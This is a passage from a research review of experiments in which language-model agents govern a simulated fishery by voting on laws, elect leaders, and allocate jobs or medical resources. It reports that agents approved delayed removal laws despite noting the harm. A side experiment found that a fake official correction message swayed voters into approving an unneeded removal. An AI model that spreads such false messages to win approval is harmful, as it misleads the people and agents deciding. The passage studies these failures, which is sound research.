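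However, the measure is misleading when used alone to study collateral harm. It does not penalise removals, although a removed agent is out of the game just as a starved one is. It therefore rewards policies whose victims such a study should count. A planner told to maximise intact survival could expel four agents on the first day and score perfectly, even in the abundant lake.

The only community classed as intact among the ordinary fatal runs shows how loosely that label can apply. In round five, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed an "emergency population cap" that would remove four of the five agents, including itself. The proposal passed by three votes to two, and all three votes in favour came from agents it would remove. The run reached round twelve without starvation and counts as a success.

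The law was also not the fair lottery described in a note in its code. It ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. All five had presumably joined at the start, so they tied, and Python's sort keeps tied items in their original order. The survivor was therefore whichever agent came first on the program's list. The removals were still not collateral harm, since expulsion was the law's purpose, but agents may have accepted the law because they thought the lottery was fair.

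A better report on any of these runs would give the numbers of agents starved, removed and still present side by side. Those numbers would show that the treasury was the best arrangement Rehm tried in the fatal lake, which cannot be seen from the shared figure of 27.5 per cent.

### Which laws passed

Across the three lakes, agents under ordinary majority rule put 2,171 valid proposals to a vote and enacted 531. Rehm counts any law that can remove a member as a removal law, even if it also limits catches.

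| Type of law | Share of proposals | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limit | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with a victim named in the preview | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal, with no victim named in the preview | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| Other | 2.5% | 18.5% |

Agents often proposed removals but almost never passed them when the ballot named the agent to be removed. Rehm concludes that communities failed at voting rather than drafting, because an agent had usually written a law that could have saved the group. In the abundant lake, voters were right to reject removals because nobody needed to leave. Agents there proposed 117 removal laws, and three passed.

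Rejection is harder to judge in the fatal lake. Of the 118 removal bills that named victims, 91 would have expelled two or more agents, often including the bill's own author. Only one of those 91, the population cap described above, passed. Agents that a bill would remove voted for it 6 per cent of the time, and those it would spare did so only 18 per cent of the time, so self-interest cannot fully explain the rejections.

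Some of these bills may have deserved to fail. A full lake of 56 requires one agent to leave, but a depleted lake supports fewer agents, so a bill expelling three could be necessary or excessive. Delay may also explain why so many bills were so drastic, since the lake could support fewer agents once it was depleted. Rehm does not report how many removals the stock required when each bill came up, so we can't tell from the passage rate whether voters rejected bills out of good judgement or squeamishness.

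All seven communities that first removed a member in the first three rounds ended intact, but only one of the six that waited until round seven or later did. Rehm warns that the groups are small and that communities in good shape may be more likely to act early.

A removal law that stays in force can remove agents voters did not consider when they passed it. In another fatal run, with one agent already dead, the others voted three to one for a law whose preview correctly named the one agent it would remove immediately. The law stayed in force and, two rounds later, removed a second agent that the preview had not named.

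A bill can also make a removal depend on a condition that has not yet been met when the agents vote. The trial run then removes nobody, and the preview lists no victim. Bills with such deferred removals passed more than four times as often as bills with a named victim, and Rehm later tested this difference with controlled ballots. Across all experiments, agents enacted 66 such laws, and in 24 cases the community later removed a member.

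The clearest example of collateral harm in the live runs is a delayed removal from membership. In a fatal run with extended reasoning, agents running on Qwen 3.5 122B voted five to nil for a law that capped each agent's catch limit at an equal share of the remaining stock. A line near the end made membership conditional on an agent's limit plus its savings being at least seven. When they voted, the preview showed a limit of seven for everyone and listed all five agents as active.

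Once the stock drops below 35 units, five equal shares are less than seven units each. Two rounds after the vote, four of the five agents were gone. This repeated the problem with the equal limit calculated above, except that agents were expelled instead of starving. Nobody starved, the fishery lasted twelve rounds, and the run counts as one of the eleven successes for extended reasoning. Those four agents might well have starved without the law, so the law may have mainly changed how they left, not whether they did. But a measure about fishing certainly became one about membership, and the ballot gave no sign that it would.

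These findings come from groups of five agents that shared one kind of resource and whose laws could change only a short list of things. Several of the models are the small, cheap versions in their families. A larger community or a stronger model might draft narrower removals or find ways of saving the early surplus that didn't occur to these agents.

### Elected leaders and kings

In a milder form of government, each agent still decides its own catch. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added elections to the GovSim fishery. Most of their groups had eight agents. In groups with elections, four were candidates, instructed to play characters ranging from altruistic to competitive. In each of up to six cycles, the candidates wrote agendas and the other agents elected a leader from among them. The winner's agenda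 then guided the fishing and the discussion, but the agents did not have to follow it.

Even when leaders had only this advisory power, groups with elections caught 55.4 per cent more fish in total and lasted 128.6 per cent longer than groups with no leader, averaged over three models. Part of that gain may not come from voting. The leaderless groups consisted of neutral agents, while the groups with elections included candidates told to care about others, some of whom caught very little and so left more fish in the lake.

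Elections were most useful for avoiding a bad leader. In runs on GPT-4o whose agents were told to be honest, the lake collapsed after about one cycle under an appointed competitive leader, but lasted 5.8 cycles on average under an appointed leader who cared about the group's catch. In groups with elections, voters usually chose candidates who favoured the group, and the lake lasted 4.5 cycles.

The catch was also less equal under elections. On a scale where 1 means that everyone caught the same amount, these groups scored 0.79, compared with 0.97 under an appointed leader who cared about the group. When competitive candidates ran, they caught about eleven units per cycle, while altruists caught between three and five. This inequality did no lasting damage because agents in this fishery do not need to eat. In Rehm's fishery, an altruist who caught five units a round would starve once its savings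 ran out, and praising its restraint in an agenda would contribute to its death.

An elected leader without binding powers cannot expel anyone, which rules out the worst harm in Rehm's runs, but also cannot stop a competitive agent from taking too much. Faulkner and colleagues did not test a lake too small for its community, so it is unknown whether advice and elections would work where binding laws mostly failed.

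Borah let a dominant agent choose its catch last, after seeing what three subordinates had left. A "boss" could take up to 30 units, the same limit as everyone else, while a "king" could take everything that remained. Across six models, the share of runs in which the resource lasted was on average 53 per cent lower under a boss than in groups of equals, and 77 per cent lower under a king.

Bosses and kings took fish under rules that the experimenter had set, so neither figure measures harm from a policy that an agent made. The comparison still helps to interpret Rehm's single rulers, who could legislate for everyone but had no special right to the fish. It also shows how much one limit on a powerful agent can matter. GPT-5 kept the resource going in all five runs with a boss and in none of the five with a king.

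## What voting agents knew about the harm in a law they approved

In the live fishery, removal bills passed far more often when the preview named no victim. Voters may have missed the harm because the preview did not show it, but the bills also differed in whether they removed one agent or four, and in whether the lake was healthy or had collapsed by the time of the vote. Rehm therefore ran two experiments with fixed ballots, changing only a few details of a law or of the text around it. Each vote was a single call to a model, with no debate beforehand and no fishery to live in afterwards. The experiments are less realistic than the live runs, but they show much more clearly what a voter knew.

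### A conservation law with an unused removal clause

The law in the first experiment came from a live run in the fatal lake, which cannot feed all five agents. An agent running on Mistral Small 4 wrote it as an emergency conservation measure that applies once the stock of fish falls to a set threshold. The law limits each agent's catch to what the agent needs, beyond its savings, to survive the round. It then removes any agent whose last catch and savings total less than the seven-unit ration. In the trial run before the vote, the law set catch limits but no agent met the condition for removal, so the preview showed no victim. The law passed.

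The removal clause can expel an agent that could have survived. Suppose an agent catches five units and spends its last two units of savings to make up the seven-unit ration. It survives the round and could catch seven units in the next. But under the clause, its last catch of five plus its savings of zero falls short, so it is expelled. Any such expulsion would be collateral harm. The law is meant to save fish, yet the agents most at risk are those that took the least from the lake.

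Rehm does not report whether the clause removed anyone. The community failed regardless, since no agent was alive at round twelve in any of the five fatal runs in which Mistral Small 4 governed by ordinary majority vote.

### Five versions of one law

Rehm turned the law into a template and varied the stock threshold that triggered it and what it did to the agent it selected. With a threshold just above the current stock, the law took effect at once and the preview showed its effects. With a threshold of ten units, which was below the stock on every ballot, the law had no immediate effect and there was no preview. The law either expelled the selected agent or set that agent's catch limit at seven units, enough to live on. In addition to these four combinations, a fifth version delayed the removal but included a true sentence saying which agent the law would remove if the stock fell to ten.

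On every ballot, one agent had caught five units in the last round and the others seven each, so the clause always selected the same target. The voter was the target on half the ballots. The lake varied between abundant, tight and fatal, and voters saw either a one-sentence summary of the law or its full source code. The eight models from the live runs voted five times on each combination, producing 2,382 usable ballots.

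| What happens to the target | When | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Removed, and named in the preview | At once | 8.3% |
| Given a safe catch limit | At once | 60.1% |
| Removed | Later | 54.7% |
| Removed, and named in an added sentence | Later | 32.6% |
| Given a safe catch limit | Later | 63.0% |

The harmless versions are there because voters might dislike an emergency fishing law for reasons unrelated to removal. The penalty for harm is the approval that the law loses by removing the target instead of protecting it:

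$$\text{penalty} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{protects}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{removes}).$$

An immediate removal lowered approval of the law by 51.9 percentage points, while a delayed removal lowered it by 8.3 points, or 84 per cent less.

Seven of the eight models approved the delayed removal more often than the immediate one. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the largest difference, approving none of its 60 immediate removals and all 60 of its delayed ones. The exception, GPT-5.4 Nano, rejected nearly all of both. The agreement among seven models is better evidence than the number of ballots, because some models answer the same ballot the same way almost every time, so repeating it adds little information.

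### Most voters saw that the law removed someone

To test whether voters had approved the delayed removal without noticing it, Rehm searched their written reasons for words that describe a removal. Such words appeared in 66.7 per cent of the reasons when voters saw the summary and in 80 per cent when they saw the code. The figure was 2.7 per cent for the harmless version of the same law, so voters were not using these words out of habit.

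Voters who read the code still approved delayed removals far more often than immediate ones, at 35.4 per cent compared with 4.2 per cent. Among voters who saw the summary, the rates were 74.3 and 12.3 per cent. The code made voters warier of every version, including the harmless ones, but it hardly changed how much a delayed removal lowered approval. The drop was 6.6 points with the summary and 9.8 with the code, a difference that chance easily explains.

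The summary was slightly misleading. In the fatal version, it described the targets as agents who could not reach the ration "even with this reduced catch", which suggests that they would starve anyway. The code instead uses an agent's catch from the previous round, so it can expel an agent that was about to recover. Voters who relied on the summary therefore approved a gentler law than the one in the code. But voters who saw the code also favoured delayed removals, so the summary's wording cannot be the main reason for that preference.

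Models that noticed the removal also voted differently from one another. Every Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 122B voter that described the delayed removal voted for the law. GPT-5.4 Nano described it in 95 per cent of its reasons and never voted for a law when it did so.

### Fewer voters saw whom it would remove

A voter can know that a law removes someone without knowing whom. In the live runs, this often seems to have been true even of the agents that proposed removal laws. Of 701 such bills, 689 named no agent in the code and instead gave a rule for choosing one, such as the smallest catch. The proposer then learned from the preview whom its rule had selected. In fatal runs without extended reasoning, proposers voted for their own bill 66 per cent of the time when the preview named only other agents, but 19 per cent of the time when it named the proposer. The preview named the proposer on 74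 of these 133 bills. An agent that had foreseen its own removal and objected to it would have been unlikely to propose the bill.

Rehm then ran a follow-up with 1,913 usable ballots to separate the effect of naming the agent from the effect of delaying its removal. The follow-up repeated the three removal versions and added an immediate removal whose preview showed only that one agent would be removed.

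| Removal | Votes in favour when the target is another agent | Votes in favour when the target is the voter |
|---|---|---|
| At once, unnamed | 16.0% | 14.0% |
| At once, named | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| Later, unnamed | 56.1% | 53.8% |
| Later, named | 50.6% | 15.3% |

The delay made a large difference to approval even when no ballot named the target. Naming the voter as the future target cut approval by 38.6 points, while naming another agent cut it by 5.5, which could be due to chance. Naming another agent made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less willing to approve a delayed removal but made Mistral Small 4 more willing.

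Voters could have worked out who was at risk, because every ballot listed each agent's last catch. But when no added sentence named the agents at risk, voters were almost as likely to approve a delayed law that threatened them as one that threatened someone else. They may have failed to apply the clause to the list, or they may have reasoned, sensibly, that a poor catch this round might not be repeated before the lake reached the threshold. Either way, they learned something from the added sentence that they had not taken from the law itself, and most of those it named voted no.

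Naming the target therefore gives it limited protection, because it has only one of five votes. If five agents voted independently at the rates in the table, a delayed removal would pass about 60 per cent of the time if it named no target and 38 per cent if it named one. An immediate removal that named its target would pass less than 2 per cent of the time. Agents that share a model do not vote independently, so these figures are only rough.

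In the follow-up, the immediate removals appeared in capital letters in a list of effects, while the forecast of a delayed removal was an ordinary sentence. This difference in presentation could explain some of the apparent effect of delay. Rehm did not test a preview that simulates the law's effects up to the crisis and lists the future victim in the same format.

### Notes that changed votes more than concern

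The second experiment used a simpler law, which immediately and permanently removes one named agent. The ballot for the fatal lake included the arithmetic showing that the lake can feed four agents but not five. Eleven of the twelve versions began with an added note, such as an appeal to the common good or a statement about what happens to the removed agent. Each voter cast a vote, gave a reason, and answered yes or no to whether it saw any morally relevant cost. The eight models cast 5,760 ballots, half with extended reasoning requested.

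| Note added to the ballot | Approve removing another agent | Approve own removal | Approve own removal, fatal lake only | Report an ethical concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 15.0% | 33.8% | 97.5% |
| The removed agent finds other work | 51.2% | 21.2% | 42.5% | 93.8% |
| The removed agent will not survive long | 39.6% | 7.9% | 22.5% | 99.4% |
| Removal requires due process | 22.5% | 5.0% | 13.8% | 98.8% |
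| Duty to the community | 56.2% | 51.2% | 91.2% | 94.6% |
| Put your own survival first | 62.9% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 93.1% |

In the fatal lake, agents accepted their own removal 2.5 per cent of the time after a note about self-interest and 91 per cent after a note about communal duty. In the abstract, Rehm attributes this difference to a single sentence, but each note is a short paragraph. The communal note also praises agents who enact hard removals and promises that their sacrifice will be rewarded. Rehm therefore treats its effect as an upper bound on what framing can do. Even so, a model's vote is hard to read as a settled view about sacrifice when a paragraph can change it this much.

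The victim's fate mattered much less. Voters' approval of removing somebody else fell by 10 points when they were told that the removed agent would not survive. Approval differed by less than 12 points between an agent that would die and one that would find another profession. Only the two Qwen models and Mistral Small 4 lowered their approval by more than 10 points on learning that the victim would die.

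The due-process note lowered approval by 28 points overall, with a drop in all eight models. It allowed removal only after a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning, and the bill met none of these conditions. The agents may therefore have been obeying a stated rule more than showing concern for the victim. More than a fifth of the votes still favoured the removal, even though the note prohibited it.

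Voters reported an ethical concern on more than 90 per cent of ballots under every note. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because every law in this experiment removed someone and the question asked about "any morally relevant cost", which encourages a yes. In the first experiment, voters reported a concern on 92.6 per cent of ballots with an immediate removal, on 74.4 per cent with a delayed one, and even on 39 to 48 per cent with a harmless law that removed nobody. They were therefore more likely to report a concern when a law did harm. Delay reduced reported concern by 18 percentage points but raised approval by 46, so voters do not seem to have approved the delayed removal only because they stopped noticing its harm.

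Among five models whose ballots could be paired, extended reasoning changed 252 votes from no to yes and 124 from yes to no. Of the 252 new yes votes, 238 came with an ethical concern both before and after the change. The reasons for these votes mentioned harm about as often as the earlier reasons for voting no, but the share that mentioned necessity rose from 30 to 56 per cent. The models appear to have still considered the harm but given more weight to the group's survival. Rehm calls this analysis exploratory because a written reason may not be what produced the vote.

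False information could also get a harmful law passed without hiding the harm. In a small side experiment on Qwen 3.5 Flash, Rehm searched for a message that would win votes for a removal in the abundant lake, where nobody needs to leave. The most effective message was a fake official correction claiming that food was running out and that the victim had agreed to go and would be looked after. Approval rose from 3 of 40 ballots to 37, and 33 of those 37 came with an ethical concern.

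### How far to trust a yes or a no

A model's yes-or-no answer can reflect the wording of the question as well as the model's judgement. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral answers changed when the options were relabelled from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) measured several such effects separately by reversing questions, swapping the order of the options and replacing the answer words. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 leaned strongly towards the word "no" and towards the option printed last. Both tendencies would favour a no vote on Rehm's ballots, which asked for "YES or NO".

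This may be why Sonnet 4.5 approved only 10 of 60 ballots on the harmless law that acted at once. In Huang's tests, GPT-5.4 Mini instead tended to give the affirmative verdict, whichever word expressed it. The absolute approval rates in both of Rehm's experiments are therefore poor measures of what the models value. Comparisons between versions are safer because the answer format stayed the same. The exact size of the differences is still uncertain, since Huang found that these tendencies matter most when a model is close to undecided.

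### Why delay might make harm easier to approve

Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful action more severely than an equally harmful failure to act. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that this bias is stronger in language models than in people. According to their preprint, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), the bias probably arises when developers fine-tune models as chatbots.

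The models in that study were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested thirteen models, including Sonnet 4.5, on 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and a friend can end its suffering. In the first question the friend waits for the driver's word, and in the second the friend will go ahead unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" to both "Will you have your friend do it?" and "Will you stop your friend?" has chosen not to act both times, even though the outcomes for the deer are opposite. Sonnet 4.5 did this in 18 per cent of pairs, and the other models in between 6 and 55 per cent. Lee and colleagues chose scenarios on which moral theories disagree, and these bring out more of the bias towards inaction than ordinary ones.

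Rehm's main result may arise because voters feel less responsible when a rule will select the victim later than when they can see the removal they are authorising. Neither of Rehm's experiments tests this explanation directly, but it fits the result better than a simple preference for inaction does. Voting yes is an action whether the removal happens now or later, so a preference for inaction should lower approval of both.

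Voters might instead give less weight to harm because it lies in the future. Research on how models value delayed money gives this explanation little support. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that GPT-4o discounts future money along a hyperbolic curve, as people tend to. On such a curve, a sum $A$ that arrives after a delay of $D$ days is worth

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

today, where a larger $k$ means less patience. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) put $k$ at 0.0016 for a Claude and a Gemini model, far below the usual human figure. At that rate, money would have to be about nine years away to lose 84 per cent of its value, the share of the penalty that delay eliminated in Rehm's replay. Discounting of harm could work differently, and the evidence on money is itself mixed, since *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' choices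 did not follow an orderly discounting pattern at all.

Uncertainty about whether a removal clause will ever take effect is a more plausible explanation than delay alone, because a clause that never takes effect hurts nobody. If voters were estimating that chance, a delayed removal should have lost the least support, relative to its harmless counterpart, in the abundant lake, where five agents can eat their fill indefinitely and the stock need never fall to ten. It lost the most there, 22.6 points, compared with 5.2 in the tight lake. In the fatal lake, where five agents eating normally would exhaust a full stock within three rounds, the removal was 2.8 points more popular than its harmless counterpart. Scarcity also gives voters a reason to want fewer agents, so these results don't rule out uncertainty, but they do show that voters weren't approving the clause only where it was unlikely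 to apply.

Self-interest explains why voters turned against a delayed removal when the ballot named them, but not why they were far more willing to approve a delayed removal than an immediate one when it named someone else. In those cases, the evidence best supports the explanation that most voters saw the harm but gave it less weight when the law delayed it. Why they did so is not known.

### What a "no" vote costs in the fatal lake

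Rejecting a removal can be less humane than approving it. Suppose that the fatal lake is full, nobody has savings, and the five voters reject a law that would expel an agent called Blair. If everyone keeps taking seven units, by the third round there is too little left to feed all five, and Blair survives only if another agent starves instead. Expelling Blair at the start would end Blair's game two rounds sooner than starvation would, but the other four would reach the end.

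Omission bias may be more relevant here, because it can seem that nobody caused the deaths that follow a rejected bill. Rehm's ballots can't separate this bias from other reasons for voting no. A paired test like the one Lee and colleagues used could, by asking one group of voters whether to remove Blair and another whether to stop a removal already under way. A model that answers "no" to both would be choosing inaction regardless of the effect on the five agents.

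Voters responded to the arithmetic when the ballot stated it. In the second experiment's fatal lake, with no added note, the seven models that could use extended reasoning approved the removal on 34 of 70 ballots with reasoning off and on 53 of 70 with it on. In the ordinary live runs, voters passed only two of 118 bills that named a victim in the same lake. The comparison is loose because many of those bills would have removed several agents at once, but it suggests that some live voters rejected removals without working out what would happen if the bill failed.

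The replayed law shows the opposite mistake. Its delayed clause takes effect when the stock falls to ten, which cannot support even one agent for long. If a single agent takes seven units, the remaining three grow back to only six. In the fatal lake, voters approved the delayed removal 54.7 per cent of the time and the immediate one 18.4 per cent of the time, even though the delayed removal would come too late to save the other agents.

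## An allocator that gives work to some recipients and little to others

Rehm's voters had at least a summary of each law before they approved it. An allocator that decides case by case may leave only its record to read. In October 2025, Shi and colleagues published a benchmark for such an allocator, which assigns jobs to twelve weaker models. The allocator's score depends on how much the models produce and how evenly it spreads the work among them.

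### A mayor with twelve workers

In the prompt, the allocator is the mayor of a small town. Its workers are open models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, under names such as AAA and LLL. The jobs are maths problems and questions that require facts from several sources. A worker earns a commission for every job it receives, even if it fails the job, so a worker that gets no jobs is excluded from income.

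Each run has 50 jobs. For each job, the allocator writes out its reasoning and names a worker, and the program checks the worker's answer. If the worker fails, the allocator can give the job to another worker, up to a limit, so a run takes roughly 100 assignments. Shi and colleagues grouped the jobs so that the same workers tend to do well throughout a run. This keeps the two goals in conflict, because the allocator can raise output by favouring a few workers or spread the income by using them all.

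At the start, the allocator sees each worker's scores on five standard tests. After every assignment, it also sees each worker's number of jobs, success rate, average cost and return, along with the town's overall return and Gini coefficient. Even an allocator that disregards the Gini coefficient knows that the work is unevenly spread. This makes foresight easier to establish here than in Rehm's fishery, where the preview could leave out a law's future victim.

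The score for a run is

$$\text{score} = (1 - G) \times \frac{\text{total reward}}{\text{total cost}},$$

where $G$ is the Gini coefficient of jobs received. The second factor is the return on investment. Only correct answers earn a reward, and the cost of an answer is its length divided by the speed at which that worker generates text. A large model that solves most jobs slowly can therefore have a lower return than a small one that solves fewer.

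The first factor, $1 - G$, measures fairness. If $k$ of the twelve workers share all the jobs equally and the rest get none, it equals $k/12$. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean that six workers do all the jobs, but it can also arise when all twelve get some work.

### How one failure can end a worker's income

Suppose an allocator has three workers, Dora, Eli and Femi, and each can solve 60 per cent of jobs. It gives each worker one job, then always picks the one with the best success rate so far.

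Dora completes the first job, while Eli and Femi fail theirs. Dora's success rate is 100 per cent and the others' is zero, so the allocator gives Dora the fourth job. If Dora fails that one, the rate drops to 50 per cent, which is still the highest. Later failures can't bring it down to zero, and Eli and Femi can't raise theirs without another job. After 30 jobs, Dora has had 28 and the others one each. The Gini coefficient is 0.6, close to the maximum of 0.67 for three workers.

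The town gains nothing from this, because all three workers are equally good. If Eli were better than the others and could solve 80 per cent of jobs, the town could even lose output. Eli would still have a one-in-five chance of failing the first job, and the town would then solve about five fewer of the remaining 27 than if Eli had done them. To find out whether a worker's poor record is accurate, an allocator has to keep giving that worker some work.

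The benchmark's allocators can reason more flexibly than this rule, but they receive similar signals. In sample feedback printed by Shi and colleagues, the twelve workers have had 26 assignments between them. One worker has solved one of its two jobs, and the program labels its return "high". It labels the returns of the other eleven "low", including three workers that have had only one job each.

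An allocator can also exclude workers before any work is done. In the same sample, LLL has the highest average on the initial tests and has received four jobs, the most of any worker, without solving any. Across the full experiment, some models relied heavily on those tests. The correlation between a worker's initial scores and the number of jobs it received was 0.88 for Grok 4 and 0.80 for GPT-5-High, compared with 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3. The initial table did not show what each worker cost, so an allocator that relied on it could easily favour slow, expensive workers.

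Shi and colleagues computed all the workers' answers in advance, so the workers' abilities never changed. A worker given little work lost income and the chance to improve its record but kept its skills, whereas a person left without work for long might lose skills as well.

### Twenty models and four simple rules

Shi and colleagues tested 20 models and four mechanical rules. The table shows a selection. Its last column gives each model's position on Arena, a popular ranking of chat models.

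| Allocator | Score | Fairness (1 − G) | Return | Chat rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (1st of 20) | 30.13 | 0.594 | 53.89 | 25 |
| Kimi-K2 (3rd) | 28.48 | 0.637 | 47.61 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (5th) | 27.98 | 0.490 | 68.93 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (13th) | 24.20 | 0.525 | 48.20 | 1 |
| Grok 4 (16th) | 22.20 | 0.619 | 34.93 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (19th) | 18.66 | 0.444 | 46.79 | 1 |
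| GPT-5-High (20th) | 17.97 | 0.415 | 44.26 | 2 |
| Rule: fewest jobs so far | 36.46 | 0.959 | 38.90 | – |
| Rule: best returns so far | 31.24 | 0.250 | 122.19 | – |
| Rule: random | 27.63 | 0.817 | 33.80 | – |
| Rule: one of the six best returns | 17.01 | 0.534 | 34.25 | – |

GPT-5-High distributed work about as unevenly as if it had given jobs to five workers and none to the other seven. Every model distributed work less equally than random assignment did, and 18 of the 20 had a fairness score below 0.6. Random assignment also scored higher overall than 15 of the models, and always choosing the worker who had received the fewest jobs scored higher than every model.

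The models distributed work very unequally but gained little efficiency from it, although Shi and colleagues conclude that most models accept severe inequality in favour of efficiency. The average model had a return of about 54, compared with 34 for random assignment and 122 for the rule that followed the best returns. Relative to random assignment, the models produced more than half of that rule's extra inequality but less than a quarter of its extra return. Grok 4 excluded far more workers than chance would have and gained almost nothing from it. Much of the exclusion therefore looks more like poor judgement about workers than a hard but productive trade-off.

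Models with higher chat scores tended to be worse allocators, with a rank correlation of about −0.6 between chat and allocation scores. The exact order of the allocators is less certain. Claude Sonnet 4 is listed fifth, but its published averages for fairness and return multiply to about 34, more than the leader's 32. All 20 models date from 2025, so their ranking is weak evidence about current models.

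### Shorter reasoning, threats and promises

In a further test, Shi and colleagues told nine models to explain each choice in one short sentence. Inequality rose in eight of them. The average increase in the Gini coefficient was about 0.08, equivalent to one more worker out of twelve losing all its jobs. DeepSeek-V3's coefficient rose from 0.41 to 0.58, one of the largest changes.

The paper interprets this as models becoming more utilitarian when they think less. But returns rose in only five of the nine models and fell slightly on average, so the extra inequality did not reliably produce more output. The limit did not shorten o3's answers, which averaged about 365 tokens with or without it, yet o3's Gini coefficient rose by 0.04 and its return fell by about 11. Changes of that size may therefore be noise, or a reaction to the wording of the instruction.

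Shi and colleagues made the allocation fairer by adding one of four persuasive messages to the prompts of ten models. A threat of dismissal and a promise of a stronger position as mayor each raised fairness by 0.08 on average, but lowered returns by 6.3 and 7.3 points respectively. The other two messages, which appealed to justice and shared values, raised fairness by only 0.02 to 0.03. Claude Sonnet 4 reacted most strongly to the threat, which raised its fairness by about 0.23 and lowered its returns by about 18 points. None of the messages made any model spread work as evenly as random assignment did.

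The paper concludes that models respond better to concrete consequences than to moral arguments. That doesn't follow, because the threat and the promise both began with the order "You must be fair to ensure the welfare of each member", and the moral appeals contained no such order. Testing the order alone would show whether the threat added anything.

### Whether the models value output above equality

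The models' behaviour could come from the prompt rather than a settled value. The basic prompt contains an instruction to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", but doesn't explain how to weigh the two. It then gives an example in which a worker called Mark fails a job, John Doe solves it, and the mayor gives John Doe the next one too. The example presents the first step of the exclusion described above as behaviour to follow. Shi and colleagues did not test a prompt without the example, so its influence is unknown.

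"Utilitarian" is also a questionable name for the behaviour, because maximising return on investment serves whoever wants the jobs done, while a utilitarian mayor would also count the workers' well-being. Workers earn a commission for each assignment whether or not they succeed, and a first commission probably matters more to a worker than a thirtieth. A utilitarian mayor could therefore have good reason to spread the work.

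Unequal work does not necessarily mean deprivation either. Nobody in this town needs a minimum number of jobs to survive, and the published scores do not show how many workers got none. If everyone had enough to live on, a high Gini coefficient might mean little more than that some workers were busier than others, while a low one would not guarantee that anyone had enough, as the equal catch limit in Rehm's lake showed. To measure collateral harm, a benchmark would need to set a minimum income and count the workers below it.

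The scoring formula also contains a moral choice. Because it multiplies fairness by return, a 10 per cent loss in one cancels out roughly a 10 per cent gain in the other. Under this formula, the rule of giving work to whoever has had least scores higher than the rule of following the best returns. If the formula used the square root of fairness instead, the first rule would score about 38 and the second about 61. Neither version is neutral, and an allocator that ranks highly under the original formula could do badly under the square-root version.

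Models also apply different standards when they receive a share instead of allocating it. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, asked models and people whether they would accept a given share of a pirate treasure. The models required stricter forms of fairness than the people did. The comparison is loose because these were mostly different models from the mayors, but it is a further reason not to infer from one allocation game that models are generally indifferent to equality.

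### Kidneys, clinic places and rent money

Models that ration medical care often avoid choosing between people when they can. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) asked 12 models to allocate one kidney between two patients. One patient had quit heavy drinking, drug use or smoking, and the other had no such history. The models could pick either patient or let chance decide. Seven of the models did the task both with and without extended reasoning.

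About 68 per cent of people in an earlier human study gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful history. Models with extended reasoning did so 9 per cent of the time, and other models 25 per cent. Most models chose a random draw almost every time. The models rated the patient's responsibility for the behaviour nearly the same as people did, but rated it much less fair to base the decision on that responsibility. In many of their written reasons, they acknowledged the patient's responsibility but favoured equal treatment.

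This is evidence against a general habit of punishing a poor record. It is weaker evidence against putting output first, because the two patients would have benefited equally, so choosing at random sacrificed no benefit. In the town, by contrast, a worker's record also helped predict what the next job would produce.

*Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (Gandhi and Balas, 2026) found that GPT-5-chat had strong preferences between patients when it had no option of a random draw. The study gave the model 30,618 pairs of patients competing for one of seven services, such as a fast appointment or a grant for rehabilitation equipment. According to the prompt, both patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit. They differed only in details such as race, age, job and connections.

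The model chose an Indigenous patient over an otherwise identical White patient in an estimated 81 per cent of pairs. It chose someone with a high-status job over an hourly worker in 31 per cent, a major hospital donor over a non-donor in 32 per cent, and a 90-year-old over a 60-year-old in 41 per cent. These figures are averaged over both positions on the page, and each would be 50 per cent if none of these details mattered. The model also chose whichever patient came first in 77 per cent of all pairs.

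The model did not consistently give priority to disadvantaged patients, a policy some ethical theories would defend. For example, it was slightly less likely to choose an unemployed patient than an hourly worker. Gandhi and Balas acknowledge that forcing the model to choose probably exaggerated these preferences by turning irrelevant details into tie-breakers. They tested one model on one day in October 2025.

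Repeated decisions can turn such preferences into exclusion, even without any record of past performance. Suppose a patient applies for three services and each time competes with a rival who is identical except for having a less prestigious job. With a 31 per cent chance each time, the patient would get nothing about a third of the time, compared with one time in eight if the odds were even. This would happen without anyone writing a rule against people with prestigious jobs, and any single decision could pass for a close call.

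Equal treatment can also leave someone without care. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 cases, each with two defensible options that served conflicting values. Where one option served the fair use of resources, models chose it between 57 and 70 per cent of the time, more often than options that served any other value. They mostly favoured equal distribution over priority for those in greatest need. In these cases, objecting that a costly therapy takes too much of the budget counts as favouring equal distribution, so an "equal" choice can deny treatment to a severely ill patient.

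Models respond differently when they divide money, and can give one person a little less, than when they allocate a kidney to a single recipient. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models share $10,000 among people asking for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the requests were identical except for the names, the models overwhelmingly split the money equally. When the requests also described different situations, which made the test less obvious, the average gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121.

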